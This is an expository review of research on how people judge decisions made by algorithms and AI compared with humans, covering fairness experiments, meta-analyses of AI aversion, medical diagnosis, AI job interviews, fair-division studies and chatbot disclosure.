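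One study that Starke and colleagues review is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to automated decisions. Across decisions in the media, health and justice, people saw no significant difference in fairness between humans and machines. They thought the machine was fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice, two of the areas where Bigman and Gray found aversion. But the researchers asked different questions, and a person might think that a machine would sentence defendants even-handedly and still believe that no machine should send anyone to prison.

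People may also distinguish between deciding what is right and enforcing a rule that others have already settled. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, report five studies in which consumers viewed AI more favourably than humans as enforcers. A clothing company, for example, may have promised not to buy from factories that use forced labour. A human inspector might overlook a violation to please colleagues who need the stock, but people assume that an AI has nothing to gain. A machine's lack of human desires seems to disqualify it from moral judgment, but is an advantage in enforcement.

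This resembles the distinction between mechanical and human tasks and has a similar weakness. Everyone can agree that forced labour is wrong and still disagree about whether a factory that holds back wages until the end of a contract is using it. Enforcing the rule then requires moral judgment, which a company may be hiding when it describes the job as mere compliance.

### Identical forecasts from a person and a model

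Predicting whether someone will repay a loan seems mechanical, because it relies on records of income and debt and the answer eventually becomes clear. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) used this task to compare a person and a machine that perform equally well. They showed each of 179 Americans ten loan applicants, with a prediction for each applicant and then the true outcome. Some participants read that the predictions came from a credit analyst, and others that they came from a statistical model. Both groups saw the same predictions, including four incorrect ones that a reliable borrower would default.

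At the end, participants who thought a model had made the predictions rated them 0.33 standard deviations less fair and 0.41 standard deviations less understandable than did participants who thought an analyst had made them, although both groups had seen the same information.

There was hardly any gap until participants saw the first mistake. The result therefore looks more like the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found than like an objection to machines forecasting repayment, which would contradict the idea that people accept machines for mechanical tasks. It also bears on whether people object to machines using human skills badly or to machines judging people at all, which Lee's scenarios left open. Here a model judged people by arithmetic, and participants did not mind much while it was right. The evidence is thin, since a typical participant saw only about two applicants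 before the first error, and no participant was applying for a loan.

In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner offer an explanation for the gap in understanding. They found that people overestimate their understanding of human decisions more than their understanding of algorithmic ones, partly because they assume that other people decide the way they would themselves. Someone who would turn down an applicant with large debts assumes that an analyst would reason the same way, but doesn't assume this of a model. If so, part of the manager's advantage in all these studies rests on a mistake. People would have considered an employee's circumstances themselves, so they credit him with doing so whether or not he did.

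In some settings, people think automated decisions are fairer than human ones. Starke and colleagues, in a review that Marcinkowski co-wrote, report this result from a 2020 study of university admissions by Marcinkowski and colleagues. Students rated AI decisions as fairer both in the process and in how places were shared out. This goes against Lee's pattern, because choosing students is much like choosing job applicants, a task for which her participants thought a manager was fairer. One possible reason is that the students were at a German university. Many German degree courses choose applicants largely by their school grades, and students who are used to that may see admission as a calculation that a human could only interfere with.

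The wording of the question may also matter. In another survey in the review, 54% of respondents said that AI or a computer would make a fairer decision than a human, and 33% chose the human. People probably think of human favouritism when they answer a general question like this, and of what a machine might overlook when they read a story about one employee.

### When people expect a human to be prejudiced

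If machines seem less biased, they should appeal most to people who expect prejudice from a human. Newman and colleagues found no sign of this in their first four studies, where the preference for human decisions did not vary with participants' gender or ethnicity. But their scenarios gave participants no particular reason to suspect the managers or the human resources team of prejudice.

Experiments that do supply a reason have found a difference. In an American study of policing by Miller and Keiser (2020), which Starke and colleagues review, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones only when they felt that the human decision-makers did not represent their group. Pethig and Kroenung (2023) let unemployed women choose whether a person or an algorithm would evaluate their chances of finding work. The women were more likely to pick the algorithm when the alternative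 was a man than when it was a woman. In both studies, people's preference for the algorithm depended on which human it would replace, which is easy to miss in an experiment that mentions only "a manager". The work by Nyilasy and colleagues on ulterior motives is consistent with this, though it concerns self-interest more than prejudice.

A machine can lose this advantage if its mistakes fall on one group. One study in the review found people more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes from an algorithm than from a human, perhaps because they did not think the algorithm meant any harm. Mok and colleagues found the reverse. For half of their participants, all four wrong predictions were about women, and for the rest, two were about women and two about men. The model's perceived fairness fell further relative to the analyst's when all the errors were about women, and by the end people thought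 a biased analyst about as fair as an unbiased model.

The participants' comments show the same double standard. Of the 34 informative comments about the model, 8 mentioned unfairness, compared with 4 of the 44 about the analyst. Two people who had seen the analyst wrongly predict default only for women wrote that the analyst was fair. An employer who buys software to avoid suspicion of prejudice may therefore attract more suspicion if the software's errors fall mainly on women.

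## What pooled studies show, and how attitudes change over time

Most experiments on automated decisions cover only a few tasks, and their results depend on the scenario, the wording and who took part. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so that the peculiarities of any one of them matter less. Researchers first have to put the results on a common scale, since one study may use fairness ratings and another the percentage of people who follow a machine's advice. They often use Cohen's d, a standardised effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of people's answers:

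d = (average for the machine − average for the human) ÷ standard deviation

A negative d means that people favoured the human, so d has the opposite sign to the human–machine gap. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whatever the sign. In Lee's experiment, fairness ratings for work assignment had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the gap of 0.31 points gives a d of about −0.3. Her gap for work evaluation gives a d of about −2.4, about three times the benchmark for a large effect.

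Researchers also look for moderators, which are features of a study, such as the type of task or the year, that are associated with larger or smaller effects.

### When people prefer the machine

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies include Lee's experiment and many others central to the debate, such as those by Dietvorst, Logg, Castelo and Newman and their colleagues. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI to a human only if AI seems more capable at the task and personalization, or taking account of one person's particular circumstances, seems unnecessary. The average effect (d) was 0.27, in favour of AI, where both conditions held and −0.50, in favour of humans, everywhere else.

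The studies covered 93 different decisions, from forecasting sales to diagnosing cancer. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much personalization the task needed. The table shows the average d for each combination, after the researchers removed eight outliers. It also includes Lee's four tasks, but their placement is inferred from her pilot survey (for capability) and her participants' comments (for personalization), not from the coders' ratings.

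| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 (work assignment) | −0.43 (scheduling) |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 (none of the four) | −0.36 (hiring, work evaluation) |

Scheduling is the hardest task to classify as mechanical or human. A manager who looks only at predicted customer numbers would group it with work assignment, but Riley, who has to travel and may have plans, would not. MIT Sloan describes a similar disagreement about sorting résumés, which a recruiter may consider impersonal and an applicant very personal.

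People may want a human to do a task because they doubt AI can do it or because they think it calls for personalization. The label "human task" combines these two reasons, while the rule separates them. In MIT Sloan's examples, people tend to prefer AI for estimating the period of a painting, although that seems to take a trained eye. They resist AI for recommending films because taste is personal, even though they may well think it capable. They also resist it for running an experiment with human participants, which needs little personalization, because they doubt AI can do it.

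People did not clearly object more to a machine that lacks both qualities than to one that lacks only one. The lowest average was for tasks where AI seemed less capable and personalization unnecessary, both when Qin and colleagues divided the tasks at the median ratings instead (−0.70) and when they kept only the better-quality studies (−0.67). People apparently mind a less capable machine at least as much when a task doesn't need personalization as when it does.

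Lee's results fit the rule only roughly. Under the rule, people should prefer the machine for work assignment, but her fairness ratings leaned slightly towards the manager, as they did in the larger replication. The gaps for her human tasks were also unusually large, with a d of about −1.3 for hiring and about −2.4 for work evaluation, compared with an average of −0.36 for such tasks. Qin and colleagues calculate that about four in five new studies of such tasks should have a true effect between −0.87 and 0.15. Lee's experiment alone therefore suggests far more resistance than researchers usually find.

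### Reasoning and emotion as a rival explanation

In a test closer to the original distinction, Qin and colleagues also asked 13 coders to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each of the 93 decisions involves logical reasoning and how much it involves emotions. The coders mostly agreed. If people accept machines for tasks that involve calculation and resist them for tasks that involve emotions, the top left cell of the next table should be the highest and the bottom right cell the lowest.

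| | Little emotion | Much emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Much logical reasoning | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| Little logical reasoning | −0.51 | 0.03 |

The bottom right cell is the highest, but it is weak evidence against Waytz and Norton's view. Its 95% interval runs from −0.34 to 0.40, and only 51 of the 414 effect sizes in this analysis are in the bottom row, because the coders thought that most of the tasks involved a lot of reasoning. The top row is more reliable, and there people resisted machines more when emotions were involved, as Waytz and Norton would expect.

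Whether a task was emotional no longer mattered once the researchers accounted for how capable AI seemed. Where AI seemed more capable, the average was 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones. Where it seemed less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50. People may therefore resist machines for emotional work mainly because they think machines are bad at it.

These findings come from sorting existing studies, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Nobody randomly varied how personal the tasks were, so other features that go with personalization could explain the difference. For example, diagnosing cancer is more personal than forecasting sales, but mistakes are also more serious. Experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge support the role of personalization, because resistance to medical AI disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized.

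The capability ratings are as circular as those in Lee's pilot, and they may be out of date for some studies. The articles in the data were published between 2000 and 2022, so the coders rated some tasks decades after participants had judged them.

### Task type compared with other features

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. It examined many moderators, including whether a task was objective or subjective. The table shows average effects from the paper's full results.

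| Feature | Less resistance | More resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Objective: −0.19 | Subjective: −0.26 |
| AI's autonomy | Limited: −0.05 | Extensive: −0.28 |
| AI's performance compared with the human's | Superior: −0.11 | Inferior: −0.53 |
| Human alternative | Non-expert: 0.01 | Expert: −0.27 |
| Who judges | Separate groups judge AI and human: −0.19 | The same people judge both: −0.38 |

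The difference between objective and subjective tasks is the only one in the table that could easily be due to chance. Castelo and colleagues found a much clearer difference when they changed how they described a single task. The pooled comparison may be weaker because only 69 of the effect sizes came from subjective tasks, and because objective and subjective tasks differ in other ways that can hide the effect. Still, how much a new system decides by itself, or how well it performs, is a better predictor of how people will react to it than whether its task is objective.

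Resistance also varies with the field in which the system is used. Zehnle and colleagues found the least resistance in operations and management (−0.12) and much more in social welfare (−0.40) and in law and public safety (−0.45). Healthcare, at −0.19, was close to the overall average. Resistance in operations and management seems low compared with Lee's results for hiring and evaluation, but the category covers many kinds of business tasks.

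They also found far more resistance to robots (−0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24), though only 13 effect sizes concerned robots. Qin and colleagues report that robots strengthen the preference for AI where people do prefer it. Both results could be true if people like a robot that carries plates but not one that seems to replace a person's judgment, though neither analysis tests this.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from 119,358 people and found an average d of −0.15. They estimated the influence of 22 features together, so each estimate accounts for the other features. Acceptance of AI was 0.20 lower when a task involved a moral decision and 0.23 lower when it used sensitive personal data. They counted hiring and court rulings as moral decisions, but not investing or matchmaking. Matchmaking is a good example of a human task, so their division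 differs from Lee's.

How much authority the AI had mattered more than either feature of the task. Acceptance was 0.34 lower when AI carried out decisions with little or no human involvement than when it gave advice that people could ignore. If the estimates add up, as the model assumes, acceptance should be 0.54 lower for a system that hires applicants than for one that gives matchmaking advice, and most of that difference comes from the system's authority. Lee gave the algorithm full authority in all four of her scenarios, which may help explain why the gaps for the human tasks were so large, but not why the gaps differed between tasks.

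The three meta-analyses disagree about how study methods affect results. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects are smaller in more realistic studies, but their separate comparisons give this limited support. Resistance was slightly lower in studies that measured behaviour or paid people for good answers and slightly higher in field studies, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In the model by Li and colleagues, acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour instead of attitudes. Qin and colleagues likewise found that, where people preferred AI, the preference was weaker when researchers measured behaviour.

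The three analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement should not count as three independent confirmations. Each also averages over very different studies. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78, so little can be inferred about any particular system from the average of −0.21.

### Resistance has fallen

Lee expected the boundary between mechanical and human tasks to move as machines improved. The pooled studies do show that people have become less averse to AI. Zehnle and colleagues divided the effects by year of publication and by kind of response. One kind, judgments, includes views about competence and performance.

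| Published | All responses | Judgments | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Only 43 of the 440 effect sizes date from before 2015, so the early figures are unreliable, but the change from −0.42 to −0.12 is based on many more effect sizes. By the early 2020s, people on average judged AI about as favourably as humans, but they still felt somewhat worse about it and were somewhat less willing to use it. This would make sense if people first accept that a machine can do a job and only later become comfortable with it.

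According to Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The data can hardly establish this, because the latest studies date from 2023 and researchers probably ran many of them before ChatGPT existed.

Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year after controlling for the kind of AI, task and participants. At that rate, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years, though this is a rough estimate that assumes a steady rise. Their result makes it less likely that the apparent rise in acceptance is only due to researchers beginning to study different tasks.

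However, acceptance of AI can rise overall without any task moving from the human category to the mechanical one. If people became equally more favourable towards AI for every task, the gap in acceptance between evaluating an employee and mechanical tasks would stay the same. To show that a task had changed category, researchers would have to ask the same question about several tasks, year after year, and find that acceptance for one had shifted relative to the rest. None of these meta-analyses reports a separate trend for each task.

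### The case of medical diagnosis

Medical diagnosis is a good test of whether people's opinions of AI follow its ability. Diagnosis has long seemed to need experienced judgment, and in Langer and colleagues' survey of thirteen tasks, the British participants thought AI was somewhat worse at it than humans.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. Some of the cases involved real emergency patients. In one, the model read the patient's medical records and correctly suspected that a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, explained the illness. People tend to expect a machine to overlook this kind of detail about an individual.

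In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose, test and debate diagnoses before settling on an answer. According to Park (2026), a Korean article on the system's release, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. These doctors were generalists, but hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the cases were simulations, so the results don't show whether patients would be healthier.

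If Qin and colleagues are right, patients will not prefer AI just because it gets better at diagnosis. That improvement would move the task from the bottom right of their table to the top right, where people still prefer a human. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives skin cancer as an example, saying that patients often want a human doctor even when AI is more accurate.

But this may make the rule too strict. In the experiments that Pezzo and Beckstead re-examined, people on average preferred an AI with a better record, even for skin cancer screening. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, resistance was no longer statistically significant when AI outperformed the human. A personal task may only increase how much better a machine must perform before people choose it.

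### What people say about specific uses

Recent surveys suggest that people prefer AI for some medical tasks and humans for others. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management* (2026), patients could choose AI, a health professional or both for each task. Half chose AI for collecting and tracking their data, and a third chose it for interpreting the data. For treatment decisions, 35% chose a professional, and 48% chose one for personal reflection. Patients who found AI useful were more likely to want it for treatment decisions, while those with a better relationship with their health professional were less likely to. The appeal of a human may therefore depend partly on who the human is, as it did for the unemployed women who chose between an algorithm and a male or female evaluator.

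Professionals make similar distinctions. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (2026), clinicians compared AI with a human on tasks they had used AI for. The table shows the percentage who thought AI was better.

| Task | AI better than a human |
|---|---|
| Preparing administrative documents | 72% |
| Clinicians' own emotional support | 55% |
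| Formal diagnosis | 45% |
| Talking directly with a client | 43% |
| Treatment planning | 39% |

Paperwork ranked first among the thirteen tasks, as expected, and diagnosing mental illness ranked last. More surprisingly, over half of those who had used AI for their own emotional support thought it better than a human, and more clinicians rated it better than worse at talking with clients (43% against 37%). These results show that some people who know the work well, and have used AI for it, see little reason to reserve it for humans. The clinicians' higher opinion does not prove that views have changed, because people who try AI for a task probably expected it to be useful.

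People still prefer humans for other human tasks. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) asked 283 people whether they would rather have advice from AI or a human on ten topics, on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 63. Technology and software, at 46, was the only topic where the average favored AI, and the preference for a human was strongest for dating and relationships. Castelo and colleagues found much the same contrast with their advertisements for dating and financial advice.

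*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 works on public attitudes, found that people tend to support AI where it seems to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and are more sceptical where it seems to replace judgment or threaten their rights, as in surveillance. This may explain why people accept AI more readily in medicine than in some other fields. It also suggests that people may approve of AI in diagnosis only if a doctor stays involved.

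Attitudes toward automated work evaluation, the task that Lee's participants most wanted to keep from a machine, show little sign of change. The replication published in 2022 found the same preference for a manager, and the later German study did not cover fairness, so it can't show a trend. Better software may change opinion more slowly about work evaluation than about medical diagnosis, because a bad evaluation is harder to detect than a wrong diagnosis.

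## What people do when the decision affects them

Most participants in the studies so far rated a decision about someone like Chris or Jayln, or imagined one about themselves, and had little at stake. A real applicant who objects to a machine has to weigh that objection against the chance of a job. In a few experiments, researchers have observed people in that position or with less at stake, such as a few euros or a share of some work. Their behaviour often differs from what the ratings suggest, and not always in the same direction.

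### Job interviews with an AI voice agent

The largest of these experiments concerns hiring, a task for which Lee's participants rated a manager well above an algorithm. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other businesses. From March to June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. The researchers randomly assigned 13,557 of the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, and 13,396 to a group in which the applicant could choose between the two.

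A voice agent is software that turns the applicant's speech into text, uses a language model to write a reply, and reads the reply aloud. This one followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics, including where the applicant lived, whether they could work shifts, and what jobs they had done before. At the start of the call, it said that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning, and a recruiter used both the test and the interview to decide whether to offer them a job.

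The table shows the percentage of all applications in each group that reached each stage.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) again report 12% more offers and add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

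These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they amount to only about one extra offer per hundred applications. Most of the gain in retention comes from the extra offers. Among applicants who received an offer, 53% of those interviewed by a human and 56% of those interviewed by the AI were still in the job after a month.

The company's recruiters had not expected this. When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed them, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and only 15% predicted that using the AI would lead to more job offers.

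One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI's interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended only about 7% for such reasons. Participants in the German study by Pomrehn and Wehner had expected an algorithm to give workers less chance to show what they could do. In these interviews, applicants probably got more of a chance from the AI, because it was not under time pressure.

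Applicants reacted similarly to the two interviewers. Among those offered a job, about 94% accepted after a human interview and 92% after an AI one, a difference that could be due to chance. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average likelihood of recommending the company was 8.84 after a human interview and 8.97 after an AI one. They found the AI's conversation less natural but the interview about equally fair. A smaller share reported gender discrimination by the AI (3.3%) than by the human interviewers (6.0%), but the 6.0% represents only about 20 people.

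These ratings probably make the AI look a little better than it was. Only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and those who disliked the interview most may not have responded. In about 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to keep talking to a machine. In another 12%, the applicant was unresponsive or distracted, compared with 7% of human interviews, so some people may have objected without saying so.

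The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there.

### Who judges the answers

These applicants mostly went along with a machine doing a human task. But the machine only collected information, and they knew a person would use that information to decide. In Lee's hiring scenario, the algorithm chose who went through to the final interviews. The two results are compatible if people don't mind a machine asking the questions as long as a person judges the answers.

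Recruiters relied less on the AI's interviews than on their own. When a recruiter had conducted the interview, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher chance of an offer. When the AI had conducted it, the difference was 4 points, and the recruiter gave more weight to the language test. After the researchers accounted for other differences, the figures were 10 and 7 points. Recruiters may distrust AI, or they may give less weight to any interview they didn't conduct. They never reviewed a colleague's interview, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

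Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, came closer to testing whether applicants accept being judged by a machine. In 2024 they advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to a recorded interview, in which applicants answer set questions with no interviewer present. They randomly varied whether the invitation said that an AI or the hiring team would assess the recording. They invited some of the other applicants to a live online interview with a person, and asked the rest only to click a link to confirm that they were still interested.

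| Next step | Applicants who completed it |
|---|---|
| Confirming interest | 85% |
| Live interview with a person | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 40% |

Completion was 3 percentage points lower when an AI would assess the recording. That difference could be due to chance, and its rough 95% interval runs from 7 points lower to 1 point higher. Completion differed by 28 points between live and recorded interviews, although only 94 people received the live invitation. Applicants apparently cared much more about having someone to talk to than about who would score their answers.

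This is better evidence than the Philippine experiment provides that people will let a machine judge them when they want a job. Assessing how someone describes coping with stress is surely a human task, and hardly anyone withdrew because a machine would do it. But applicants learned from the invitation only who would assess the recording, so they may have assumed that a person would make the final choice.

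Avery and colleagues also ran a vignette experiment about the same jobs, which allows a comparison between what people say and what they do. They asked 606 people with suitable skills, all of whom said they would apply, to imagine being invited to either a live or a recorded interview. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average stated likelihood of completing the interview was 8.8 for the live interview and 8.0 for the recorded one. Real applicants were also less likely to complete the recorded interview, but fewer than half of them did so, far fewer than the stated average would suggest.

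Counting only the people who answered 9 or 10 gives predictions of 69% for the live interview and 47% for the recorded one, much closer to what people actually did. But the researchers already had the real figures when they reported this comparison, and a different cut-off would have given different predictions. It is safer to conclude that a gap of less than a point on a rating scale can accompany a large difference in behaviour.

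The vignette also suggests two reasons why people drop out. Participants thought the recorded interview was less fair (6.6 out of 10 against 7.8). They also believed the employer had invited more of the applicants to it (35% against 21%), which would lower their own chances. The second reason has nothing to do with what machines can understand.

### Why most applicants chose the AI

When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. A general preference for machines would contradict most of the research on hiring. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, the researchers suggest that applicants may have thought the AI fairer, liked a more standardised interview, or found the AI more convenient.

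Convenience must have mattered somewhat, because the AI could call at any hour, even straight after the invitation. Among people hired after applying online, the typical wait for an interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a recruiter. The decision then took longer with the AI, because recruiters were slower to review interviews they had not conducted. From application to first day at work, the typical applicant waited 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human. Applicants choosing an interviewer could see that the AI was available sooner, but they probably didn't know that the decision would take longer.

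Some applicants came to a recruitment office and took the AI's call there. Convenience should have mattered less to them, yet 69% still chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied online. The way the company asked may explain some of the difference. In the offices, a recruiter asked applicants to choose. Online applicants who did not answer the invitation in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose, at a point when it was easiest to stay on the line.

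Another hiring experiment shows that the same kind of AI technology can look popular or unpopular depending on whether it saves applicants time or takes up more of it. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. Only 1,108, about a quarter, completed it. The researchers didn't compare this with a human interview of the same length, so the result doesn't show that the other three quarters objected to AI.

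Applicants' attitudes to AI only weakly predicted whether they chose an AI interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel asked applicants what effect they expected AI to have on them at work. Of those who expected a positive effect, 77% had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected a negative one. Anyone who used a survey about workplace AI to predict that the second group would avoid the AI interviewer would have been wrong about most of them.

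### What the choice tells an employer

Applicants may also choose the interviewer they think will make them look better. Those who chose the AI scored lower on average on the language test (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and on the reasoning test (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100). An employer who noticed this could treat the choice as evidence of ability.

In a 2026 paper, Jabarian and Reshidi used data from the same experiment to model the effects of letting applicants choose their interviewer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes three situations they modelled. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses, because applicants pick the interview that suits them and the employer hires more of them, including some poor matches. If the employer uses the choice as evidence without applicants knowing, it hires more accurately, which helps able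 applicants and hurts less able ones. If everyone knows that the choice counts, the employer and able applicants still gain slightly, and less able applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

In the model, offering a choice can work against some of the people who object to machines, even though it seems like an obvious way to respect them. It could also be unfair to individuals. The average difference in test scores is small, so many people who choose the AI are more able than many who choose a human. An employer would still have a reason to think less of an applicant who picks the AI because she can only talk after a late shift.

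The evidence that weaker applicants prefer the AI is not very strong. Applicants took the tests after the interview, so the interviewer may have influenced who took them. When Jabarian and Henkel compared people who had chosen an interviewer with people randomly assigned the same one, the differences were smaller, and after adjustment three of the four could have been due to chance. The recruiters also couldn't see whether an online applicant had chosen the AI, so the harm to weaker applicants is a prediction of the model that nobody observed at the company.

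### Dividing work and money

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, found that people resisted an algorithm's decision more when they could have settled the matter among themselves. They studied fair division algorithms, which are mathematically proven to produce fair results. For example, housemates might each enter how much they dislike every chore, and the algorithm would look for a division in which nobody prefers someone else's share.

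In a first, qualitative study, 30% of participants thought the algorithm's decision was less than fair to themselves, and 36% thought it less than fair to the group. Some had a different idea of fairness from the one in the proof. Others found it hard to express their preferences accurately as numbers. The algorithm also did not account for ordinary social behaviour, such as taking the worst chore because a friend has had a bad week. In a second experiment, Lee and Baykal found that people considered the algorithm's decisions less fair than those that groups reached by discussion, though this depended on participants' power in the group and their knowledge of programming.

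Dividing up work resembles the work assignment that Lee later classified as mechanical, and her readers thought an algorithm assigned work about as fairly as a manager. People may notice the human side of such a task only when they know the others involved. But here the alternative to the algorithm was a discussion, in which participants had a say, while the algorithm only gave them a form to fill in. They might have resented a human outsider just as much for dividing the work from the same forms.

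Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, compared an algorithm with a human outsider. Their participants, nearly all students, first earned tokens by winning a coin toss, counting zeros on a screen, and solving a puzzle. The researchers then paired them and let them choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. The human was anonymous, had no stake in the result, and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm copied the judgments of 506 people in an earlier survey. For instance, when one player had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other none, 76% of those people had left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same.

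How much a lucky winner should share has no correct answer, so this is a moral decision and, on most definitions, a human task. Participants still chose the algorithm 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to choose it mainly when the human might be biased. To test this, they sometimes revealed which of two paintings each person preferred, because even a trivial preference like this can lead people to favour those who share it. When they did, the share choosing the algorithm was almost the same, at 64%.

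After seeing the decisions, however, participants rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point better on 7-point scales for fairness and satisfaction, even after the researchers accounted for the final allocation of tokens. The evidence of a difference in fairness ratings was weak. Participants who got the decision-maker they had asked for were no happier with the result.

The same people preferred the algorithm by one measure and the human by another. They may have chosen the algorithm because of how it was described. Participants read that it drew on the views of several hundred people, while the alternative was one stranger whose views they didn't know. Some may have chosen it because they wanted the majority opinion, not because they preferred a machine. The stakes were also low, with average earnings of €8.72.

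The algorithm also made some decisions that no common principle of fairness recommends, because it treated each type of token separately. For example, it could let one player keep the winnings from a coin toss but share out what the other had earned by counting. About 13% of its decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Inconsistency lowered fairness ratings by 1.4 points whether a human or the algorithm had decided, which was far more than the difference in ratings between the two. Participants tolerated decisions that followed a principle other than their own, provided the decisions were consistent with it.

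### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The best-known result on disclosure comes from an experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from people or chatbots. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. The chatbot's ability was the same in both cases, so customers must have reacted to the disclosure.

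More recent experiments in hiring have found much milder reactions. The AI interviewer in the Philippines also said at the start that it was an AI, and only about one applicant in twenty refused to continue. In the American experiment, telling applicants that an AI would assess the recording had no detectable effect on completion. People have become much more used to AI since 2019, which probably explains some of the change.

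But job applicants who hang up lose a chance of work, while customers lose nothing by hanging up on a sales call. A low refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence of how applicants feel than it would be of how customers feel. Debt collection is in some ways a closer modern counterpart to selling, because the person called has good reason to end the conversation. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI agents were less effective than humans at collecting debts by phone. Debtors may find it easier to break a promise made to a machine, so the difference may not be due to disclosure.

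### What could explain the different results

Acceptance seems to depend heavily on what the machine replaces. Lee and Baykal's algorithm replaced a discussion in which people could argue their own case, and many of them objected. Chugunova and Luhan's replaced a stranger whom nobody could influence, and most people preferred the algorithm. In the Philippines, the AI took over a structured interview from a recruiter who often had little time. If this explanation is right, a call centre worker who can talk to her manager about a bad month has more to lose from automated grading than one whose manager only reads the figures. But no experiment has directly varied what the machine replaces, and it is easy to find such a pattern once the results are known.

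Experience may matter more for how people judge a machine than for whether they try it. Most of PSG's applicants chose an AI voice agent, although PSG believed they had no experience with one. Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose before they had seen the algorithm decide anything and gave their ratings afterwards. That order could explain some of the contrast between their choices and their ratings, although the algorithm's inconsistency was not the only reason for the lower ratings.

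A bad outcome can matter more than who made the decision. In the redistribution experiment, people who lost tokens rated the decision 0.9 points less fair, while having a human decide raised ratings by only about 0.24 points. Jabarian and Henkel found no such sign of resentment. They invited some applicants to take a survey right after the interview and others after the final decision, and the average ratings were about the same, even though most applications ended without an offer. Perhaps people who fail to get one of many similar jobs just apply for the next, or perhaps the most disappointed applicants ignored the survey.

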